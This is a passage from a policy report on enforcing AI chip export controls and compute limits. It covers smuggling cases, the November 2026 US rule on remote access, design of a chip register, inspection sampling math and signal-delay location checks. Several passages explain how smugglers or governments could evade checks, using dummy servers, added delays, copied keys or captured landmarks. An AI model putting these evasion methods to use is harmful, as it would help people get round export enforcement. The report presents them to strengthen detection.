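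In the other case from March 2026, three men allegedly planned to buy servers in the name of invented customers in Thailand and sell them in China. In October 2023 they ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for $170 million. One company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. According to Gerut, the men had discussed how to convince compliance staff that the buyers were in Thailand. If the allegations are true, ordinary checks on a customer can stop a large order, at least when the forgery is poor. But a rejected buyer can try another seller, unless sellers tell each other which buyers they have refused.

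Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most uncertain case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion from 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia's inspectors found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. Some of the other 50,000 may have been in unopened boxes. Huang testified that Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of these chips went to China.

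C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and that its ultimate owners may have links to China. Under a controlled handover, a regulator would have asked about this before the first delivery. Instead, Nvidia sold Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of hardware before asking what was in the boxes. The register would also have listed the identifier of each unconfirmed chip, so investigators would know which 50,000 chips to look for.

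### Renting chips without moving them

Even if a control on shipments works perfectly, a forbidden user can still get computing power by sending training data to a data centre abroad and bringing back the finished model. With 10,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about a month at the utilisation assumed earlier. The shipping records would show only that the chips had reached an approved buyer and stayed there.

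Chinese engineers reportedly did this in March 2025. They flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on rented servers with Nvidia chips, and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into the report. The Chinese company had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore became stricter, the data centre asked it to register a company in Malaysia, Tom's Hardware reported. Checking the customer's name and address would have shown a local company, so the operator needs to know who owns its customers.

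This arrangement appeared to be lawful. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS advice that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. As controls on China tightened, demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out rented chips, so they understate how much foreign computing power Chinese companies could use.

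### The American rule of November 2026

An interim final rule meant to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Two parts of the rule deal with servers and data centres.

One part applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days.

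The supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. It must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, and in effect must refuse the transfer, unless it can resolve the doubt.

The rule also covers chips that customers already have. An operator that later starts renting computing power above the limit to the listed companies needs permission first, even if the original sale was legal. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

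The other part requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, unless the deal involves only approved companies. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

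Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence for the five countries, but their suppliers must file monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, these must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They do not have to include the chips' identifiers. An official could learn that 8,000 H200s went to a site in Malaysia but could not tell whether a chip found in Shenzhen was one of them. Adding the identifiers would take suppliers little work, because the server makers can read them automatically.

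The limit of 12,000,000 TPP applies to a single data centre or to linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if they form a network that shares resources and workloads, even if the connection is only digital. So a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. If it combined the chips for one training run, the data centres might count as linked, but no operator would necessarily know about the other nine. Regulators would have to compare customer lists across companies to find out.

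The text also does not cover Chinese customers who rent chips in data centres in the United States, because those chips are never exported. An agreement on a compute threshold would have to cover every member's data centres and limit what anyone may train, whatever their nationality.

The rule may also face a challenge in court. BIS now says that renting out chips in this way was already illegal under its October 2023 rule. Morrison Foerster calls such statements about past deals contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress to control remote access. If a court agrees that BIS needs those powers, it could strike down the part on data centres and leave the licences for physical exports in place.

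### Who would enforce the controls

BIS has to enforce these rules along with controls on exports to Russia and on thousands of other products. It had a budget of $191 million in mid-2025, according to CNAS. The profits from three reported smuggling cases probably came to about $140 million, more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. Congress has since approved another $44 million. For fiscal year 2027, the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, which Gerut reports would double the workforce. That implies a current staff of around 540 for all controlled goods in all countries.

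Large penalties are a poor measure of success against smugglers. In the twelve months to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for sending semiconductor technology to China illegally. At least $347 million of this came from Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Cadence, which makes design software. Such companies have assets and a reputation to protect, whereas a shell company can close before anyone fines it, and its owners may live in a country that will not extradite them. Investigations also take years, and by the time they end, a smuggled accelerator has done much of its useful work.

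More staff would allow more frequent end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there and what they are used for. BIS is due to get additional export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The checks also need to improve, since smugglers have prepared for them with dummy servers and copied labels. Officials should arrive without notice, choose servers at random and read the chips' identifiers. If 30 per cent of the servers in a building were dummies, a random sample of ten would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 1 per cent were dummies, officials would have to test about 300 servers for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

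Software that reports a chip's location could make some visits unnecessary, but it works only once the server is on. While servers are in transit, investigators can use hidden trackers to see where a shipment goes and who receives it. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they thought smugglers might divert. Smugglers who know about hidden trackers can search the crates for them. Hidden trackers are useful for following suspects, but openly tracking every crate would be better for routine deliveries, because a tracker that stopped reporting would itself trigger an alert.

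BIS also depends on foreign customs services, because its own officers cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia without the Malaysian government's consent. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). The seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport the following year shows that a local service can intercept servers before they leave the country. A shared register would let customs officers check whether anyone had approved the export of each server in a suspicious shipment.

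Insiders could provide evidence that inspectors would miss. A scheme with thousands of dummy servers needs people to build, label and move them, and some of those people might report it for a reward. CNAS recommends a programme like the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. Tips to that programme have led to at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report export violations. Rewards would work best against companies that can pay a large fine. If the buyer is a shell company with no assets, the government would have to pay informants from a separate fund. Without that fund, it would get few reports about the buyers most likely to disappear.

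## Installing chips in controlled facilities and keeping the register

After delivery to its buyer, an AI chip usually spends most of its useful life in one data centre. In a tracking regime, this must be a controlled facility, which a regulator has approved and inspectors can visit or monitor continuously. The register lists the chips that should be there, and inspectors must verify, year after year, that they are the ones in the building.

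### Admitting chips to a facility

Most of the parts of an admission procedure appear in proposals by Shavit, by Scher and Thiergart and by Avellar and Grunewald. For a delivery of 100 servers with eight H100s each, the procedure could work like this:

1. The regulator approves the site before any chips arrive. The operator submits a floor plan, a map of the racks, the capacity of the power supply and the names of the staff who will deal with inspectors. Inspectors walk through the building, note the exits and decide where to put cameras.
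2. When the crates arrive, an inspector watches the operator check the seals and match the serial numbers to the shipping record, as in the controlled handover.
3. Technicians switch on the servers without connecting them to any outside network. Each chip then proves its identity with its secret key. With an outside connection, a dummy could forward the inspector's question to the real chip in another country.
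4. The inspector watches technicians mount the servers and notes the rack position of each.
5. The inspector puts a numbered seal on each server's case, so that nobody can take out a chip without breaking the seal, and checks that a camera covers the rack.
6. The operator and the inspector both sign the register entries. The operator is now responsible for the 800 chips.

Because people can forge serial numbers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming a chip's identity cryptographically while it is switched on, although this takes more time. The extra effort is small at admission, since technicians have to start every server anyway. Inspectors could therefore test all 800 chips this way and compare the physical fingerprints of a few with the factory's measurements.

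The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests that inspectors be able to reach a facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. It also proposes that governments keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can, which makes it easier to compare a building's actual power use with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart warn that this comparison is difficult if a building contains chips of different ages or many ordinary servers. It is still worth making because it can expose undeclared chips that a check of the listed chips would miss.

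### What the register contains

Scher and colleagues' draft requires each government to list the location, type and quantity of its chips, how the chips are connected to each other, and their identifiers where available. Investigators looking for a missing chip would need more detail.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Fused identifier, package number and key certificate | Establishing which chip the entry describes |
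| Model, TPP and memory | Converting the chip into H100-equivalents |
| Facility, rack, server and seal number | Finding the chip during an inspection |
| Owner, operator and their ultimate parents | Noticing a change of control when the chip has not moved |
| Large customers who rent the chip | Comparing customers across several operators |
| Connections to other chips | Calculating the size of the cluster |
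| Status | Separating installed chips from those in transit, in storage, under repair, failed or destroyed |
| Date and method of the last check | Judging how good the evidence is |
| All earlier entries | Tracing the chip back to its last confirmed holder |

An entry should change only when two parties with different interests agree on what happened. If a seller could report a sale alone, it could divert chips and report them as sold to an invented buyer. The following rules combine the draft's requirements with the handover procedure described earlier.

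| Event | Who reports it | Who confirms it | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or takeover | Seller and buyer, in advance | Regulator, after checking the new owner | New owner; same location unless the chip moves |
| Move | Sending operator, 14 days in advance | Receiving operator and an inspector | "In transit", then the new location |
| Repair | Operator, before breaking the seal | Repairer on receipt, inspector on return | "Under repair" |
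| Replacement | Operator and manufacturer | Inspector who admits the new chip | Separate entry for the new chip; the old entry stays open |
| Failure | Operator, within a day | Manufacturer and inspector, after a test | "Failed", but still counted as working |
| Destruction | Operator, in advance | Inspector who watches it | Closed, with a certificate |

The draft requires 14 days' notice to move chips. The agreement's technical body must also approve every move, and inspectors may watch it. Governments would submit a complete, updated list of their chips at least every 90 days, which is too slow to be the main safeguard. A thousand H100s can finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so they could disappear after one list and complete the run well before the next.

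The regular list is better suited to reconciliation. If a facility starts the quarter with 100,000 chips, receives 5,000, sends away 3,000 and destroys 400, it should end with 101,600. That total includes chips in storage. Until they return, chips sent away for repair count as departures, and the repairer has to account for them.

### From Shavit's directory to legislation

In 2023, Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners because inspectors who want to check a random sample of a company's chips first have to know which chips it has. Someone would have to update the directory whenever an owner resold or damaged a chip. Shavit thought data-centre operators could report these changes fairly easily, and he would exempt the few data-centre chips that individuals buy.

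Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check enough of a world stock of 10 million chips to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. Each would check 1,000 chips a year, which would be easier if owners sent the chips to a central place. Today's stock of about 20 million chips would require roughly twice as many inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's inspectors would also read logs of each chip's activity, which requires special firmware.

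Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis examined whether the United States could set up a register by itself. It concluded that the president could order BIS to create one but could not give the bureau extra money without Congress. Registering new chips would be simple, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market. Sales between two foreign companies would be much harder to cover, because Washington would have to greatly expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Convergence Analysis also expected allies to object to the surveillance.

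American records are still far from a register. According to Avellar and Grunewald, licence applications and export filings give BIS the total number of chips shipped to a buyer, but not how many are at each site now. Data centres in the Data Center Validated End User programme had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but Holland & Knight report that the rule of November 2026 abolished the programme. The government thus lost one of its few requirements to count chips, even as it gained power over who may rent them abroad.

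The Chip Security Act could partly fill this gap. PRIA, a website that summarises bills, describes a version that would let the Commerce Department record the current location and end user of each covered chip after export, information that licence holders might have to supply. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted regular on-site audits or inventories as a security measure. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in mid-2026, starts with a government assessment of possible measures, so the final text may be weaker. Eastland reported that the Chip Security Act, like the MATCH Act, is due to become part of the annual defence bill, but it is not yet law. It would not create a register of chips inside the United States.

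Other governments have started to ask for similar information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare those imports with the exports other countries report.

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also mentions a proposal to keep the register on a blockchain, a shared database whose past entries are very hard to alter. This would stop someone from secretly rewriting a chip's history, but it would also preserve false entries, and only a physical check can establish whether a chip is at its registered location.

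### How many chips to check

Suppose a facility declares *N* chips, *m* of which are missing. An inspector picks *n* chips at random from the register and asks to see each of them. The probability that the sample contains none of the missing chips is approximately (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵐ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, the inspector needs to reduce this probability to 5 per cent, which gives:

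*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*m*))

For a facility with 100,000 declared chips, the results are:

| Chips missing | Random checks needed | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 79 | 3,700 | 3.7% |
| 16 | 17,000 | 17% |

The last two rows correspond to limits discussed earlier. With 79 H100s, someone could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, and 16 is the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. In Shavit's formula, the inspector can pick the same chip twice, which raises the last figure to about 18,700 but hardly affects the others.

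The calculation assumes that every chip on the register is equally likely to be picked and that the operator cannot predict the choice. It also assumes that nobody can return a missing chip before the inspector checks for it and that the inspector always recognises a dummy. If half the dummies passed the check, the inspector would need twice as many checks. The formula does not cover chips that were never on the register.

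Each server holds eight chips, so an inspector who opens one can read all eight identifiers. The inspector would have to open about 2,100 of the 12,500 servers if the 16 missing chips came from 16 different servers, and about 9,700 if they were two complete servers. However, removing two complete servers is harder to hide, because it leaves empty spaces in the racks unless the cheat installs dummies that look right and use a realistic amount of power.

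Inspectors can also spread the checks over time. With 1,000 new random checks a month, they would have a 91 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 79 chips within three months, long before those chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. For a loss of 16 chips, the chance is 15 per cent in the first month but about 85 per cent within a year. That may be soon enough, because 16 H100s would need about five years for the same run.

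To find a loss of 79 chips among 20 million worldwide, inspectors would have to check about 750,000, which would take 750 people working for a year at Shavit's rate. Finding a loss of 16 chips would take about 3,400 people. At that scale, software would have to read most of the identifiers, and inspectors would mainly check that the replies came from the right building.

### Gathering chips in fewer places

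Putting chips in fewer buildings makes them easier to inspect and guard. If 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, inspectors have to travel to 100 places, and each place needs its own fence, guards and cameras. A cheat also has 100 sets of staff to bribe or threaten and needs only one of them to cooperate. The number of random checks stays the same, since finding a loss of 16 chips takes about 17,000 checks whether the chips are at one site or 100.

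Consolidation also makes it easier to stop a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point, which provides a last resort if inspectors cannot rule out forbidden training. Scher and colleagues add that other states could more easily disable the chips of a government that broke the agreement. Governments may see this as a reason to refuse, since the sites would also be easy targets in a war.

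Of the eight proposals, only the one by Scher and colleagues requires consolidation. It would leave large data centres where they are and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues accept that security features in the chips could eventually make consolidation unnecessary, but think those features would take another two to five years to develop.

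Once the chips are in a controlled facility, cameras watch them between inspections, because an inspector who counts the chips in January and again in June cannot tell whether some were elsewhere in March. The IAEA uses cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch test stands for missile engines. The main new danger is fake video. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera within view of another and giving it a cryptographic identity, so that an inspector can tell which device produced the picture. Laser scanners could monitor the same area, so a cheater would have to deceive two different systems at once.

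Monitoring a facility's gates makes it harder to remove chips unnoticed. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the exits of certain former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and, in some cases, X-ray them. An accelerator fits in a rucksack, so guards at a data centre would have to search people and bags as well as lorries. Scher and Thiergart think the fences and cameras data centres already have would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

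Surprise inspections give the operator no time to prepare and can reveal a substitution that happened before the cameras arrived or that a fake video concealed. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore compare the people they meet with the names in the site approval.

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of such measures in November 2024:

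| Measure | Feasibility | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Less than 1 year |
| Counting chips and checking their identifiers on site | High | Less than 1 year |
| Jointly monitored fences and gates | High | Less than 2 years |
| Chips that can prove their identity securely | High | 1–3 years |
| Chips or packaging that reveal tampering | High | 1–5 years |

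These rough judgements were not based on trials, and they assumed strong political support. The shorter periods have since passed without any group of states building such a system, which seems to reflect a lack of political will more than technical limits. Technical progress also matters for the last two measures, but a year after the ratings, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advances towards chips that inspectors could monitor securely from a distance.

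### Repairs, false failures and storage

Claiming that a chip is broken may be the easiest way to take it out of a controlled facility. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year. At that rate, a facility with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, and facilities worldwide would replace about 90,000. Those 90,000 chips would be more than enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year if someone diverted all of them in working order.

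An operator who reported 530 failures instead of 450 could hide 80 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A high failure rate alone would not prove that chips were hidden, because the rate depends on the chip model, its age and the cooling. The study's rate of 0.45 per cent is also a weak benchmark, since it represents only about five replacements a year among 1,056 chips. Inspectors therefore have to see the failed chips.

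Scher and colleagues' draft counts a failed or surplus chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, and forbids owners to salvage or sell the parts without permission. The hardest case is a chip so badly damaged that it cannot output its identifier. A cheat could pass off a faulty die from the factory as such a chip, which is another reason for factories to destroy their rejects on site. Inspectors would have to rely on the unbroken seal on the server and on film of the technician removing the chip.

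Repairing chips on site would reduce the number that leave the facility. The operator could keep registered spares in the building, put each faulty chip in a sealed container and send the containers to the manufacturer in batches, with an inspector present. The manufacturer should not be able to close a faulty chip's register entry by sending a replacement. Otherwise the replacement would take the faulty chip's place in the count, and the faulty chip could go anywhere once repaired.

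Facilities will remove far more chips to retire them than to repair them. If 20 million chips last five years on average, their owners will retire four million a year, or about 11,000 a day. A government with a secret project could still use these old chips, even though they are slower and use more power than new ones. Inspectors could handle this many chips only at a few large destruction sites, where they would scan the chips automatically and watch machines shred them.

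Chips in storage are hard to check because they have no power, so inspectors cannot query them for their identity or location. Until the owner unpacks the chips, inspectors have to rely mainly on the server maker's seals. Cameras in the storeroom would make those seals more reliable. A limit on storage time would also help, because owners would have to install the chips or explain why they had not.

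### Substitution after an inspection

An operator could pass an inspection with genuine chips and replace them with dummies the next day. It could also move the same chips from one facility to another ahead of the inspectors, who would then count them twice. To prevent double counting, the regulator could forbid all moves during an inspection and check several of the operator's sites on the same day. Seals and cameras make it harder to swap chips after an inspection, but only if someone investigates every broken seal and every gap in the footage.

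Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a check that requires an owner to send specific chips to an American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. This spares both sides a visit and adds few chip replacements to those data centres already make. BIS could lend the owner spare chips in the meantime. The staff who receive the chips would need training, because a cheating owner might put the right serial number on a different chip.

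The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. It is not very strict for nearby countries, because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. A smuggler might return one or two chips in time, but returning several hundred at once without attracting attention at customs would be much harder. Requests for large random batches would therefore give better evidence than occasional requests for single chips.

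### Comparison with nuclear material

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a chip register to nuclear material accounting, the system that states and the IAEA use to track uranium and plutonium. The comparison works well for the daily routine. A nuclear plant records what enters, leaves and remains, and inspectors check these records against the actual stock. They use seals and cameras to avoid remeasuring everything at each visit. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities this way, according to Scher and colleagues.

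Chips are easier to count than much nuclear material. Uranium is often a powder, gas or liquid, which inspectors have to weigh and analyse. Every measurement has a small error, so a large plant's measured total can differ from its records even if nobody has stolen anything. Chips are separate objects, each with its own serial number. If the register lists 100,000 chips and inspectors can find only 99,999, they can use the serial numbers to identify the missing one.

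Missing chips, however, are harder to find than missing nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that detectors at a gate can pick up, and working with them leaves traces in dust that inspectors can find. Chips emit no such radiation, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a lost or stolen AI chip is hard to distinguish from other computer equipment at a distance. A chip regime therefore depends more than a nuclear one on preventing losses and noticing them quickly.

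Both systems can also miss anything undeclared. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. Similarly, every entry in a chip register could be correct while a government trained a forbidden model on chips it had bought before tracking began.

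## Checking remotely that a chip is where the register says

Inspectors can visit a data centre only occasionally. Between visits, a regulator could send test signals to its chips over the internet and use the reply times to calculate the maximum distance to each chip. This method, location verification by signal delay, has become the main technical proposal for catching smuggled AI chips. Congress is close to passing a law that could require it, and Nvidia has begun requiring some customers to use a tool that checks location.

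More familiar ways of locating a device are too easy to fool. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) points out that satellite signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and that researchers have faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200. Methods that rely on internet addresses or nearby wifi networks are just as cheap to fool.

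### Turning time into distance

The check adds timing to the secret-key test described earlier. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal covers the distance twice, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

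If the reply takes one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away, unless the signal travelled faster than light does in fibre. The chip may be much closer, because network equipment and signing also take time. Another computer next to the landmark cannot answer for a distant chip, because it lacks the chip's key. It would have to forward the number to the chip and wait for the reply, which would add to the measured time.

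Brass and Aarne illustrate this with measured network times for a landmark in Osaka and a chip that a Japanese company has registered in Tokyo. A signal between the two cities took 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka. That rules out China, though not quite North Korea. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal would have taken 24.24 milliseconds each way. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka, an area that includes much of China. Such a slow reply would be a good reason to investigate, though it would not prove that the chip is in Shanghai.

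A single landmark puts the chip somewhere inside a circle. With several landmarks, the chip has to be where the circles overlap. Suppose that landmarks in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres apart, query the same chip:

| Round-trip time | Distance limit | Area where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms to Singapore only | 200 km | 126,000 km² |
| 2 ms to both cities | 200 km from each | 18,000 km² |
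| 4 ms to both cities | 400 km from each | 268,000 km² |

Adding the second landmark reduces the area where the chip could be to a seventh. If detours and congestion then double both measured times, that area becomes 15 times as large, even though the chip has not moved.

### Slow networks and deliberate delays

Internet data often takes detours. Brass and Aarne give the example of data that travels 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, via Stockholm and Munich, when the direct distance is 7,500. They also found that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. A round trip of 356 milliseconds shows only that a chip is within 35,600 kilometres of the landmark. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so that measurement can't rule out any location.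 Landmarks therefore need to have fast connections and be fairly close to the chips, especially in the countries around China.

A regulator also has to decide which signal speed to assume. Someone cheating with a radio or laser link could send signals faster than light travels in fibre, so the cautious choice is the speed of light in a vacuum, at which one millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of 150 kilometres. But Brass and Aarne estimate that chips that are where the register says would then fail the test often, perhaps more than half the time, because ordinary connections are too slow to prove that the chips are near.

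Operators can delay a chip's replies, but they cannot make them arrive sooner than physics allows. A firm distance limit is therefore safer than an estimate of the chip's most likely position, because added delay can only make the chip fail the test. In one study that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers who added delays to distort such estimates could shift a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

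The method is precise enough for most export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, while a chip in Singapore could answer in one or two. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with documents that gave their destinations as Malaysia and Singapore. Signal checks could have exposed the false destinations if the servers were online and someone had set them up to reply.

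Enforcing a compute threshold requires a more precise location, because the register lists the building where each chip should be. To distinguish an approved facility from a warehouse 5 kilometres away, a landmark at the facility would have to receive the chip's reply within 0.05 milliseconds, and signing the reply probably takes longer than that. The best methods that Brass and Aarne found have a median error of just under 10 kilometres, and they achieve this only with many well-placed landmarks. Remote checks can therefore confirm that a chip is in the right region, but inspectors still need seals and cameras to confirm the building.

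### Silent chips, unknown users and stolen keys

A chip can reply only if it is switched on and connected, so signal checks cannot locate chips in storage, in transit or turned off. These checks would not have settled the Megaspeed case if the missing chips were in unopened boxes.

A chip may fail to reply because it is broken or stolen, or because of a power cut or a new firewall. Some operators also keep their machines offline for security. If one in 200 of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips failed to reply for harmless reasons, that would be 100,000 chips, more than a thousand times the 79 H100s needed to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. Regulators would do better to look for patterns. One chip that fails to reply is probably broken, but 800 from the same order may be on their way to another country. A lasting change in reply times can also be a sign that someone has moved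 the chips, although a new network route has the same effect.

Even a prompt reply does not reveal who is using the chip. *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri*, an article on the Italian investment site Trading Center, points out that a location check can give the same result before and after the operator rents the server to a different customer.

All of this depends on how well the chip protects its key. Someone who extracted the key could install it in another device, which would answer from the approved location while the real chip worked elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a 2026 conference paper by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying the chip by its physical fingerprint instead. The method recognised up to 100 per cent of the chips in small tests, which is promising, but the tests don't show how well it would work with millions of chips.

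### Two proposals for using signal checks

Brass and Aarne would start with software on chips that smugglers are especially likely to divert. They think existing security features on Nvidia and AMD chips could probably handle the signing after an update, so designers would not have to change the hardware. Checking that chips are outside forbidden countries would take several dozen landmarks at most. The checks would be much harder to cheat if combined with a central register, because a smuggler would need chips registered near the place where they were really running.

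How well location checks work depends on who is trying to evade them. Brass and Aarne expect even imperfect checks to deter companies that fear being caught. A government that does not mind being caught could probably get around them, though at some expense and with a risk of mistakes. It could also take over landmarks on its own territory. In a study they cite, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's estimated position by about 700 kilometres. This is a serious weakness for an agreement among rival states, since each would want landmarks close to the other's data centres.

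CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compares signal checks with physical inspections, video inspections, inventory software and requests to mail in a chip. It rates the methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and recommends a central system of signal checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Signal checks cost less than inspections and scale better, but CSET warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

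Combining the two methods works better than using either alone. Suppose a facility declares 100,000 chips, and 99,500 of them answer in time. If the keys are secure, every chip that has left the region must be among the 500 that did not, so inspectors who examine all 500 will discover every such loss. With random sampling alone, they would need 3,700 checks for a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 79 chips were gone. Even with the remote check, they would still have to sample the other 99,500, in case someone had copied keys or moved chips to a building nearby.

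CSET would at first let each company choose its own verification method. After a trial period, BIS could require the methods that had worked best. One organisation should be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales, and for reporting any that are somewhere else. That could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, because a designer that ran them itself would have a conflict of interest in having to report its own customers.

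### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The customer installs a program on its servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Before the release, an Nvidia official said the tool would estimate a chip's location from signal delays to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

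The tool was voluntary at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region now had to join to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use the tool. They will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

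Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about 0.5 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 20.2 million includes chips from other designers, so the tool covers a somewhat higher share of Nvidia's chips. Trading Center notes that Nvidia has not published the number of chips at foreign neoclouds. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of those chips the tool covers. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips.

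The customer, not the regulator, installs and manages the software. When the tool was still voluntary, Jacobs judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). Foreign neoclouds will, in principle, have to use it. But Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, and TecnoAndroid found no start date for the requirement. Nvidia also has not explained exactly how auditors will verify locations.

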